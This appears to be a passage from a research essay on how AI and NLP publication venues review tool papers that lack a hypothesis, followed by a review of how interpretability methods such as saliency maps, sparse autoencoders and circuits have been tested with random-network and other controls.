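ACL Rolling Review handles submissions for the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main ones in natural language processing. The wording of its reviewer guidelines fits tool papers less well. Under these guidelines, reviewers should begin by asking what the research question is and what the authors did to answer it. The guidelines later list an unclear "research question or contribution" as a fault, so a paper with a clear contribution should pass. But a reviewer who remembers only the first instruction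 may look for a question that a tool paper doesn't have.

The guidelines also explain how an unwritten requirement could arise. Reviewers who start criticizing on the first read tend to compare the paper with a typical one from their own subfield. If that typical paper is long and full of experimental results, they may mark down anything else for being a different kind of work.

The ACL Rolling Review guidelines quote a reviewer who complained that a paper was mostly a description of a text collection and contained "little scientific contribution", although the paper's purpose was to provide that collection for others to use. This is much like complaining that a tool paper has no hypothesis. It is only one anecdote, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't say how often reviewers make such complaints or whether the paper was accepted.

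Like SIGSOFT in software engineering, ACL Rolling Review publishes a list of 16 criticisms that reviewers should be wary of making. They include calling a method too simple, saying that the results don't beat the state of the art, and calling a paper "not novel" without citing the earlier work. Authors can report reviews with such problems. The list doesn't include the complaint that a paper lacks a hypothesis. Since the organizers built the list from problems they had seen at past conferences, this is some evidence that reviewers in the field seldom make that complaint, or at least that authors seldom object to it.

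A second list covers faults in papers, and several apply to tools. Authors may report only their best result without saying how many tries it took, as the Lantern team would if it reported only version 14. They may also tune rival methods badly, or conclude from a benchmark that models "understand" language without checking that the benchmark measures understanding. A reviewer can raise any of these faults without asking for a hypothesis.

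CVPR, a large computer vision conference, warns its reviewers against "inventing requirements not in policy". Rejecting a tool paper for lacking a hypothesis would go against that warning.

### Journals and routes for software

Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has the best rules for tool papers. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers decide whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether clearly presented findings would interest some of the journal's readers. They cannot reject a paper because its method isn't novel enough or doesn't beat the best existing results. If they are unsure whether anyone would be interested, they should generally assume that someone would.

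When a TMLR submission claims more than its evidence supports, its authors can run more experiments or claim less. Suppose a reviewer objects that Lantern has only worked on small models with planted mechanisms. The team could test it on larger models or state that the results apply only to small ones. A conference reviewer might accept the narrower claim as true but find it too modest to publish.

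TMLR's editors still judge importance later, when they give certifications to papers they consider notable. Some of these certifications allow authors to present their work at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML. A tool paper could therefore get into the journal easily but not reach the conference audience.

The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) accepts system descriptions as ordinary papers. Under JMLR's *reviewer guide*, such papers should clearly describe their contributions or the principles behind the system. For the journal's separate software track, JMLR's *Machine Learning Open Source Software* requires a description of up to four pages, a link to the code, and evidence that people are using it. Reviewers look at the documentation, how easily other programmers can contribute, and how the software compares with earlier packages in speed, memory use and features. They expect automated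 tests to cover close to 100% of the code.

Reviewers for the *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) have to install the software and check that its main functions work. According to JOSS's *Review criteria*, authors must explain who needs the software, how it compares with the alternatives, and why they built something new instead of improving an existing package. JOSS allows software that solves a problem other packages already solve. If the software needs major changes, the editors give the authors as long as they need instead of rejecting it.

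Neither software route involves a hypothesis, but both favor tools that already have users. JOSS asks for at least six months of public development and some sign of outside interest, and it rejects projects whose authors wrote most of the code in the last few weeks. A small team using AI agents might now write all of Lantern in that time. The rule screens out hastily generated code, but it would also screen out a good, well-tested new tool.

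Passing these checks wouldn't show that Lantern ranks the right components, because automated tests only confirm that the code does what its programmers intended. These routes would suit Lantern after its first paper. JMLR explicitly allows authors to submit software for a method they have already published elsewhere.

### The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS

In 2021 NeurIPS created a Datasets and Benchmarks track for work that often didn't fit with papers about algorithms. NeurIPS (2026) renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets track and widened its scope. The track's definition of evaluation now covers the processes, practices, tools and resources that researchers use to make claims about AI systems, and it specifically mentions red-teaming methods.

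Authors in this NeurIPS track choose from eight contribution types, including one for evaluation tools, frameworks and infrastructure. NeurIPS tells reviewers of these papers to judge whether the tool is usable, well documented and robust, "not just a demo". Other people should be able to install, run and extend it without help. It should also fill a real gap and have the potential for wide adoption. Reviewers should reject a paper that doesn't provide working code unless there is a convincing reason for leaving the code out.

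These criteria closely resemble those Olsen proposed for interface toolkits, and they also leave open whether a tool measures the right thing. NeurIPS addresses that problem through a separate requirement, discussed below, for every paper in the track.

NeurIPS groups red-teaming with user studies under human-centered and interaction-based evaluation. Reviewers of these papers assess the rigor of the method and must also check that an ethics board or similar body approved the research and that participants received fair pay. The ethics and pay checks make sense when authors hire 50 people to try to provoke a model, but not when a program rewords refused requests automatically. Such a program might fit better as an evaluation tool or a new evaluation method. NeurIPS lets reviewers treat the type as a guide rather than a strict category, so a wrong choice shouldn't ruin a paper's chances.

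Papers in this track don't have to "beat a baseline", meaning do better than an existing method. A rewording program with a lower attack success rate than its rivals could therefore still be worth publishing if it uncovered a weakness that they miss. A paper on an evaluation tool would still have to compare it with others, because under the guidelines an original tool "meaningfully goes beyond existing solutions". The comparison could cover design or purpose as well as scores.

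Lantern could fit either track. The list of evaluation tools includes "visualization or analysis tools supporting evaluation", so the team could submit Lantern as a way to check why a model gave a certain answer. If the team presented it as a new algorithm for studying neural networks, the main track would be the natural choice. NeurIPS draws similar distinctions in its own examples. It would put Segment Anything in the main track because the paper focuses on the model, and a well-known fairness paper in the evaluations track because it mainly defines a new measure, even though it also offers an algorithm. The Lantern team would have to choose one track, since NeurIPS rejects papers submitted to both. Reviewers have specific instructions for judging a tool in one track and only general ones in the other.

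### Whether an evaluative claim does a hypothesis's job

In its call for papers for the track, NeurIPS expects authors to explain which claims their contribution supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. An evaluative claim of this kind is a statement about an AI system that a dataset or test is meant to support.

A platform might give a model 200 faulty programs to repair and score the repairs with automated tests. The researchers might claim that a score of 60% means the model can repair about 60% of ordinary faults in small programs without help. This assumes that the answers weren't in the model's training data and that a program that passes the tests really works. The score may also be a poor guide to how well the model repairs large programs.

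An example of a hypothesis would be that models repair more faults when they write out their reasoning first. A researcher could use the platform to test this. The paper's evaluative claim, by contrast, doesn't require predicting how any model will score.

The claim can still be wrong. If models often pass the tests with repairs that break something else, a score of 60% doesn't mean what the authors said. A reviewer can look for evidence of this, such as programmers' judgments of a random sample of the repairs. Requiring an evaluative claim therefore gives reviewers something definite to judge, which Haufe thought was one reason hypotheses attracted funders.

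A paper's claim doesn't serve one of the main purposes of a hypothesis, which is to limit what researchers can choose after seeing their results. They can write the claim last and leave out any benchmarks on which the method did worse.

An evaluative claim, however, covers whether a test measures the right thing, which a hypothesis mostly does not. For a measuring tool, this is probably the more valuable protection. To make such a claim, the researcher in Hofman and colleagues' example would have to say why answers about hopelessness are a good measure of teenage depression.

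The NeurIPS demand is the closest thing to a written hypothesis requirement at a large AI venue, but tool builders can meet it honestly. It is harder to meet for people who collect data for purposes they can't yet name, because NeurIPS says that a large collection of data isn't enough unless the authors explain what problem it addresses or what claims it will support. The scientists who sequenced the human genome could have named some uses, but not most of those biologists later found. NeurIPS only asks for the intended uses, so the requirement shouldn't exclude many good datasets.

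The greater risk is that authors will write evaluative claims for show, as some biomechanics researchers seem to have done with hypotheses. "This benchmark supports claims about the safety of language models" would technically answer the question but give reviewers almost no information. NeurIPS expects claims to have support, but it accepts conceptual arguments as well as experiments, so a lenient reviewer might accept a plausible paragraph instead of a test.

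### Acceptance rates at ACL 2023

The most useful figures on how tool papers fare in practice come from the 2023 ACL conference, where authors labelled their papers with one or more of 11 types of contribution. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) gives acceptance rates for papers with and without each label. The conference accepted 46.92% of the 3,847 papers covered, either for its main programme or for Findings, a companion publication for sound work that reviewers found less exciting.

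| Label | Share of papers | Accepted with the label | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and pre-trained models | 12.14% | 56.75% | 45.56% |
| Interpretability | 25.29% | 51.8% | 45.27% |
| Data resources | 19% | 49.25% | 46.37% |
| Engineering experiment | 61.5% | 46.66% | 47.33% |

The first three labels are the closest to tools, and papers with any of them were accepted more often than papers without them. The fourth label covers most papers that propose a method to improve on the best existing results, and papers with it were accepted at almost the same rate as papers without it.

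Chance can't easily explain the two largest gaps in acceptance rates. With about 470 papers labeled as software and 3,380 without the label, chance would typically move the gap by about 2.5 percentage points, and the actual gap was 11.2. For interpretability, chance would typically move it by about 1.9 points, and the gap was 6.5. For data resources, the gap was 2.9 points, not much more than the 2.1 that chance would typically produce.

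The labels don't identify tool papers very well. Authors chose them, and the shares of all 11 labels add up to about 166%, so papers had about 1.7 labels on average. The software label could apply to a paper with an ordinary hypothesis if its authors also released their code. Rogers and colleagues note earlier research showing that reviewers reward efforts to make work reproducible, which may be why papers with this label did well. The interpretability label covered both the analysis of models and new methods for analysing them, so a paper that used an existing tool to explain why models flatter people could have had the same label as Lantern.

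The organizers had also tried to find sympathetic reviewers. They asked reviewers which types of contribution they wanted to work on, and about 85% of reviews came from someone who had chosen a type that matched the paper. They told even experienced reviewers to read a tutorial that listed 14 poor reasons for rejecting a paper. ACL Rolling Review now uses a later version of that list. If tool papers face a disadvantage at other conferences, these measures may have removed it at this one. Rogers and colleagues say they can't tell how much the matching contributed.

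They also fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a paper would be accepted to the main programme, accepted to Findings or rejected. It combined several features, including five of the labels, the paper's length and whether its authors had already posted it online. The software label had a statistically significant link with the outcome, but the data resource label didn't. Interpretability wasn't among the five labels.

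But the model explained very little. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much better it fits than a model with no information about the papers, was about 0.01, where 0 means no improvement. It predicted 52% of outcomes correctly, while guessing "reject" every time would have been right about 53% of the time. A model that used reviewers' scores and chairs' recommendations got 90% right. So labels are hardly any use for predicting whether a particular paper will be accepted, even if one of them is linked to a real difference on average.

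Some interpretability papers went to a track run by specialists, so Rogers and colleagues compared acceptance rates inside and outside it. Papers labelled as interpretability work did about equally well in both, with 52.69% accepted inside the track and 51.61% outside. Among papers without the label, 57.14% were accepted inside the track and 45.18% outside. Rogers and colleagues write that interpretability papers did 4.45 points better outside the track, but their table shows that this is the gap between papers with and without the label inside it. The percentages also imply that the highest rate, 57.14%, comes from only 21 papers, of which 12 were accepted. If one of those 12 had been rejected, the rate would have been just below that of labelled papers in the track.

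The label was therefore linked to an advantage mainly among papers on other topics. Rogers and colleagues suggest that reviewers of those papers liked to see some analysis added to another kind of contribution. If so, the figures show that reviewers welcome interpretability as an extra, but not that they welcome a paper that offers only an interpretability tool.

Nobody measured the quality of the papers independently, so the acceptance rates can't rule out bias. Reviewers could have been unfair to software papers if more than 57% of those papers deserved acceptance, but only a large difference in quality could hide a large bias. The figures are decent evidence that software and interpretability papers did not face a serious disadvantage at ACL 2023. They are weaker evidence about papers like Lantern's, and weaker still about conferences that don't match reviewers to types of contribution.

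### Complaints from authors

Authors at ACL 2023 could flag problems with the reviews they received, and they flagged 12.9% of the 12,606 reviews. The most common complaint, made about 678 reviews (5.38%), was that the reviewer had relied on a shortcut such as "not novel", "not surprising", "too simple" or "not SOTA" (state of the art). Authors flagged only 152 reviews (1.21%) for not fitting the paper's type of contribution.

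The form had no category for reviewers who wanted a hypothesis, so an author with that complaint would probably have chosen the category about contribution types. Even if all 152 reviews reported in that category had demanded a hypothesis, each for a different paper, they would have affected fewer than 4% of the papers that received reviews. Novelty and record results seem to have caused much more friction.

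These numbers could be too high or too low. Authors mostly complained about negative reviews, and 95% of the flagged reviews gave a score of 3 or less out of 5 on at least one scale. Comments from area chairs suggest that many complaints weren't fully justified. But some authors may have seen no point in complaining, and others may have added a hypothesis before submitting because they expected reviewers to demand one.

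One negative review doesn't usually get a paper rejected, either. Among papers in the main programme, 11% had a reviewer who gave a negative score for soundness, and 39% had one who gave a negative score for excitement. Reviewers disagreed a lot in general, with agreement of only about 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Tool builders therefore can't conclude much from the rejection of their paper, because another set of reviewers might well have accepted it.

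The organizers of the 2025 NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing their decisions, and 851 authors replied. The track had introduced stricter rules on how authors host and describe their data. Of the authors who replied, 58% agreed that the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, while 25% said review quality needed to improve. Their concerns included reviewers who hardly took part in the discussion, reviewers who relied on AI-generated feedback, and too much emphasis on new methods over real-world impact.

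A tool builder might plausibly make the last of these complaints, since a tool can be very useful without containing a new idea. But the organizers don't say how many authors made it. The survey is also better evidence about datasets than about tools, because 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets. The organizers don't mention a missing hypothesis among the concerns.

The organizers acknowledge that reviewers lack a shared way to judge impact in this track. A new algorithm comes with performance figures, but the value of a dataset or benchmark is shown by the research it makes possible, most of which happens later. They suggest that authors could include a section on "demonstrated impact", which would help tools that already have users but could put new ones at the same disadvantage they have at JOSS.

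None of these rules, rates or surveys includes a case of a reviewer faulting an AI tool paper for lacking a hypothesis. The complaint about "little scientific contribution" comes closest. Better evidence would have to come from OpenReview, where several AI venues publish their reviews. A researcher could collect the reviews of several hundred tool papers, look for complaints about missing hypotheses or research questions, and check whether the reviewers who made them gave lower scores than others who read the same paper. TMLR would be a good place to start. Under its reviewer guidelines, the journal makes a submission's reviews public as soon as the last one is in, so the sample would include papers it later rejected. But its lenient criteria may make the complaint rarer there than at conferences.

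Acceptance rates for each of NeurIPS's new contribution types could also provide evidence, but the conference does not appear to have published them since sending out its decisions in September 2026. The rates would be more informative for the evaluations track, where readers could compare evaluation tools with benchmarks and datasets, than for the main track, where tools have no type of their own.

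### Automated review

Unwritten conventions could become much stricter if software starts to enforce them. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes the growth in submissions. She had seen reports that the latest ACL cycle received more than 17,000, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. TMLR used to receive 500 papers in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19. Human reviewers can't keep up, so many of them are turning to AI for help.

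Hullman distinguishes two kinds of automated check. Some look for basic failures of integrity, such as plagiarism, invented citations or missing code. Others judge a paper's scientific quality by signs of good research practice, such as whether its authors registered a plan or found a statistically significant result. She considers the first kind less controversial. The second kind worries her because these signs are useful prompts for thought but unreliable as universal requirements. Once authors know what the software checks for, they will work on that and neglect other things, such as better theory or exploratory work. She thinks this can happen even if the software only advises human reviewers.

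Her examples don't include a check for hypotheses, but one would be easy to add. A language model can detect almost instantly whether a paper states a hypothesis, and an overworked reviewer who sees "no hypothesis found" beside the Lantern paper may treat it as a fault. The team, like every other team in its position, would then have a strong reason to add a sentence beginning "We hypothesize". Reviewers' habit of faulting papers for lacking a hypothesis now affects a few reviews, if it exists at all, but the check would extend it to every paper at the conference.

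Most venues don't currently let AI make such judgments. The NeurIPS evaluations track forbids reviewers to use language models, although the main track ran an experiment in 2026 with approved AI support. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, some reviewers may not use language models, while others may use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses. ICLR lets reviewers use language models if they disclose it. At TMLR, reviewers may use a model to check whether their review follows the journal's criteria. This could help tool papers, because the model could flag a reviewer's demand for something the journal doesn't require.

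The NeurIPS evaluations track already gives reviewers an automated report, which checks, for example, whether links to the data work and whether authors have filled in the required descriptions. These checks are close to Hullman's first kind. NeurIPS reminds reviewers that the report doesn't replace their judgment. In the 2025 survey, 69% of the 155 reviewers who replied found the report useful or very useful.

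Hullman wants the people who build AI reviewing systems to state how they assume each sign relates to the quality they hope to detect, so that researchers can debate those assumptions. She doesn't want to ban AI from reviewing. For a hypothesis check on tool papers, the assumption would be that tools whose inventors state a hypothesis work better than other tools, which nobody has shown. A more useful system could install Lantern, plant mechanisms in models that Lantern's team has never seen, and tell the reviewers how many the tool found.

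## Interpretability methods: what reviewers can test

Interpretability papers had good acceptance rates at ACL 2023, but acceptance doesn't establish whether the tools in them work. This is unusually hard to test. An interpretability tool produces an explanation of what a model is doing, and people need the tool because they don't have the full correct explanation, so they can't check the tool's output against it.

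Planted mechanisms like those in Lantern's test partly solve this problem, but they exist only in models built for the purpose, which may differ from ordinary language models in ways that matter. For ordinary models, researchers have to use indirect checks, and they ran many of the most informative ones only after the tools had become popular.

### Saliency maps and scrambled networks

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. If a model classifies a photo as containing a bird, the map might highlight the beak and wings. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. By 2018 researchers had invented many refinements, often guided by how good the maps looked.

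In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on the model at all. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end and working back. By the last step, nothing the classifier had learned was left, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed a great deal.

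Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map at every step. This method works like the gradient but discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with a coarser map called GradCAM, also produced almost the same map at every step. The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM alone did change, so those two methods passed.

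With integrated gradients, another popular method, the bird's outline remained visible after several steps, but the pattern of positive and negative values almost immediately stopped resembling the original. The outline remained because the method roughly multiplies the image by the gradient, and a bird is still recognizable when its picture is multiplied by random numbers.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labeled 7, and trained a model until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. If a saliency map of a medical scan would look the same for a model trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain what a model trained on the real diagnoses learned about the disease.

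The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in an image without using any model. People expect outlines to matter, so these maps seemed sensible as explanations.

A reviewer could have asked for the scrambled-network test when each of these methods first appeared. The test is easy to run and requires no theory of how networks recognize birds. Asking for a hypothesis probably wouldn't have had the same effect. "Our method highlights the pixels that matter to the model" is a hypothesis, and anyone who looked at the maps would have thought they confirmed it.

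*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's result depends on which images researchers use. When the images contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed, as the plain gradient did. So its original failure is good evidence that a convincing map may have little to do with the model, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation is always useless. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong pixels.

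Researchers have since adopted the test for evaluating such tools. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, has a separate section on randomization tests, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies one to the method it introduces. Two examples don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that a check can spread without a conference requiring it.

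### The case for falsifiable hypotheses

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make the field's most direct argument for hypotheses. They say that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and that the main obstacle to progress is a shortage of clear, falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that some possible result would prove wrong.

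The hypothesis "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. (Feature-selective neurons respond to one particular feature, such as curves, and a DNN is a deep neural network.) The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they might exist without doing anything important. A better prediction is that the network will become less accurate without them.

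The strongest version of the hypothesis predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which inputs. For example, switching off a curve neuron should reduce accuracy in proportion to how selective the neuron is, and specifically on images of round objects. The strongest version also includes a rival explanation, such as that the network stores "curve" as a pattern across many neurons. If so, removing the pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

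The weak version has misled people. In one well-known finding, researchers identified a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a review was positive or negative. Others later switched the neuron off, and the model could still judge sentiment almost as well.

Leavitt and Morcos say that an interpretability method doesn't have to test a hypothesis itself, because it can suggest one for researchers to test in other ways. But they insist that researchers verify the method. The Lantern team should therefore give reviewers evidence about Lantern, while a later paper that uses Lantern to explain flattery should state a hypothesis like the one about curves.

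They also want researchers to test explanations on people. In one study they cite, saliency maps didn't help people predict a model's answers, and in another the maps helped only a little. A tool whose stated purpose is to help people understand models could therefore pass every technical check and still fail at that purpose.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders became popular among interpretability researchers after 2023. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called an activation. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't tell what the model is representing just by looking at the numbers.

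Sparse autoencoders rest on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model fits more concepts into an activation than the activation has numbers. It does this by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few concepts at a time. An autoencoder tries to recover those directions by rebuilding each activation x from a large dictionary of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and each z says how strongly that feature is active. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the activation has 2,304 numbers and a typical dictionary has 73,728 features. In the standard version, training minimizes two things added together:

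(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part rewards accuracy. The second penalizes active features, so most z values end up at zero. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then give a language model the passages that most strongly activate each feature and have it label the feature, for example as "legal terminology".

A paper about a new autoencoder may report only that it reconstructs activations accurately with few features. Readers will usually also assume that the features are real (the model uses those directions), meaningful (the labels describe them correctly), and useful (people can do something with them that they couldn't do as well otherwise). Any of these assumptions could be false even if the reconstruction is excellent.

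The method was based from the start on the superposition hypothesis, a claim about how networks work. A reviewer who wanted a hypothesis could have pointed to it, but the hypothesis didn't settle whether the method finds the right directions.

### Are the features useful?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts. One task was to detect whether a passage contained a concept. The other was steering, which means making a model include a concept in its answers, for example by adding the concept's direction to its activations as it writes. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2, giving low grades to those that left out the concept, ignored the user's instruction or read badly.

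| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from the AxBench team | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

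Difference in means is about as simple as such a method can be. Researchers average the activations for passages that contain the concept, average those for passages that don't, and subtract. This method beat the autoencoder on both tasks. Even when researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, the autoencoder detected concepts only about as well as a program that counts words without using the model's activations.

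Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the result. They took their concepts from automatically written feature labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Using examples to choose features raised the detection score a lot, which supports this explanation, but didn't improve steering. They also had an interest in their own method doing well, though prompting beat it at steering by a wide margin.

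In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used supervision to select and label features, autoencoders came close on AxBench to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute and had averaged 0.615 for steering in the original results. So the first test was probably too harsh on the features. But one attraction of autoencoders is that they find concepts without being given examples, and supervision gives up some of that advantage.

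In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) hypothesized that autoencoder features would help in training probes under difficult conditions, such as when data is scarce or many labels are wrong. To test this, they collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences, and trained probes on the features and on the raw activations.

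To make the comparison fair, the study first chose among five ordinary ways to train a probe, using whichever did best on validation data for each task. It then added autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the test score improved. With plenty of balanced data, this method picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Autoencoders didn't help on average when data was scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than a standard probe when labels were wrong.

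They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature, with a label about living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations, where 0.5 is chance. The label was right about the English examples but overstated how general the feature was.

Earlier work had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues could partly reproduce it. When their autoencoder probes used every word of a passage instead of only the last one, they won on 19.6% of 60 datasets, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes were still mostly limited to the last word. Once those probes also had a better way to use the whole passage, the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. A reviewer who asked only whether the paper included a baseline would have missed this problem, because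 the earlier comparison did include one, but it was weak.

### Are the features real?

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the scrambled-network idea to autoencoders. They trained them on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. They then had a language model label a sample of features from each autoencoder and measured how well the labels predicted which words would activate the features.

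In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models. But features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular words, while those from trained models became less tied to individual words in later layers. The usual score didn't reflect this difference, because "the word 'bridge'" is an excellent label for a feature that responds only to that word.

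In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check exactly which directions an autoencoder recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models, four leading designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

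When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200 but still accounted for about two thirds of the variation. Many papers report how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs its input, but that accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the autoencoder has found the right features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real models while keeping parts of the autoencoders random. In the headline results, these did almost as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels predicted a feature's activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in. These figures come mainly from a version that did learn something, because its directions started out random but could then turn by up to about 37 degrees. Versions with completely fixed directions scored only 0.57–0.62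 on editing facts, though they still matched normal autoencoders in some tests of whether a single feature could detect a concept. Among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

The standard scores can't establish that an autoencoder's features are real, although some may be. Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

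### Turning a circuit into a statistical test

Other interpretability researchers look for circuits, small sets of connections inside a model that carry out a particular task. One well-known circuit works on sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A claim that certain connections perform this task is already a hypothesis, but it needs more detail before anyone can test it.

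Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, worked out what would have to be true of a perfect circuit:

- It does the task as well as the whole model. On a random example, each should have about an even chance of beating the other. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- The rest of the model can't do the task without it. With the circuit removed, the remaining model's performance should have no statistical relationship to the original's.
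- It has no unnecessary connections. Removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

They tried these tests on six circuits. Two were in models programmed by hand, so the correct circuits were known, and both passed every test. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One of these passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the circuit for Mary and John, passed none.

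On a strict reading, then, the claim about Mary and John is false. But the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections, so its discoverers had clearly found something, although about 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. A reviewer who treated the circuit as a hypothesis to accept or reject would lose most of this information.

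In the first two tests, a circuit passes if the researchers detect no difference or relationship, so a bad circuit is more likely to pass when the experiment is small or noisy. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass. A reviewer should therefore ask how large a fault the test could have detected, which is the same question as whether Lantern's planted test was severe or easy.

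### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem in a more stubborn form. Many methods produce plausible explanations of random networks, and correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest cases. The paper proposes running the whole method on many random versions of the network and counting how often they do as well as the real one:

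p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

Even a small number of random networks can be enough to reach the usual 5% significance level. With 20, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one example, probes used activations from BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a probe can probably learn that "terrible" tends to appear in bad reviews. In a second example, about parts of speech, probes on the real model's middle layers did better than those on the random versions.

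A random control tests only the hypothesis that the method finds no more in the real network than in a random one. Any team can test that without a theory of how the model works, and several of these controls take no more compute than one run of the model. The paper exempts exploratory work that aims to generate hypotheses, which seems right as long as the researchers don't also claim that a certain component performs a certain job.

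Several different explanations may fit a network equally well, a problem that random controls can't solve. Suppose either of two components is enough to make a model flatter users. Switching off one changes nothing because the other takes over, so testing components one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Switching off both would show that they do, but nobody knows in advance which pairs to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that authors report all the explanations that fit, instead of picking one.

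### The case for releasing tools early

Sparse autoencoders can also support the case for releasing tools before anyone has tested them thoroughly. Most of the criticism above was possible only because other people had the tool. AxBench and the probing study both relied on Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Two of the probing study's researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped build Gemma Scope, so they were publishing negative results about their own work.

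Outsiders found uses for autoencoders too. Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies in which these helped remove bias from a classifier, identify undesirable features a model had learned from human preferences, and stop a model from writing a certain kind of code. Each use rests on a single example, and the comparisons vary in quality, but the inventors could hardly have tested for all of them in a first paper. If reviewers had insisted on one hypothesis about one use, they might have delayed both the uses and the criticism.

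It is also unclear whether stricter reviewers would have caught the problem. One of the first autoencoder papers, in 2023, included a random control, and its labels worked much better on a trained model than on a random one. That result would have reassured a reviewer who asked for the control, but the model had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues found that the difference shrinks in larger models.

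On the other hand, the delay did harm. Researchers published at least seven more autoencoder designs between April and December 2024, mostly judging them by measures such as how accurately they rebuilt activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs as probes, the newer ones did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A few months of testing against simple methods in early 2024 might have redirected a lot of this effort. This is a reason for reviewers to ask for better comparisons in each new paper, especially when many similar designs have already been published.

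In 2025, both AxBench and the probing study judged autoencoders by practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if the features help people understand models, they should improve performance on some real task that is hard to fake. Reviewers can use such tasks even when the correct explanation of a model is unknown, because anyone can check whether a probe detects front-page headlines. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a practical benchmark also needs random controls, since a meaningless explanation can score well by luck.

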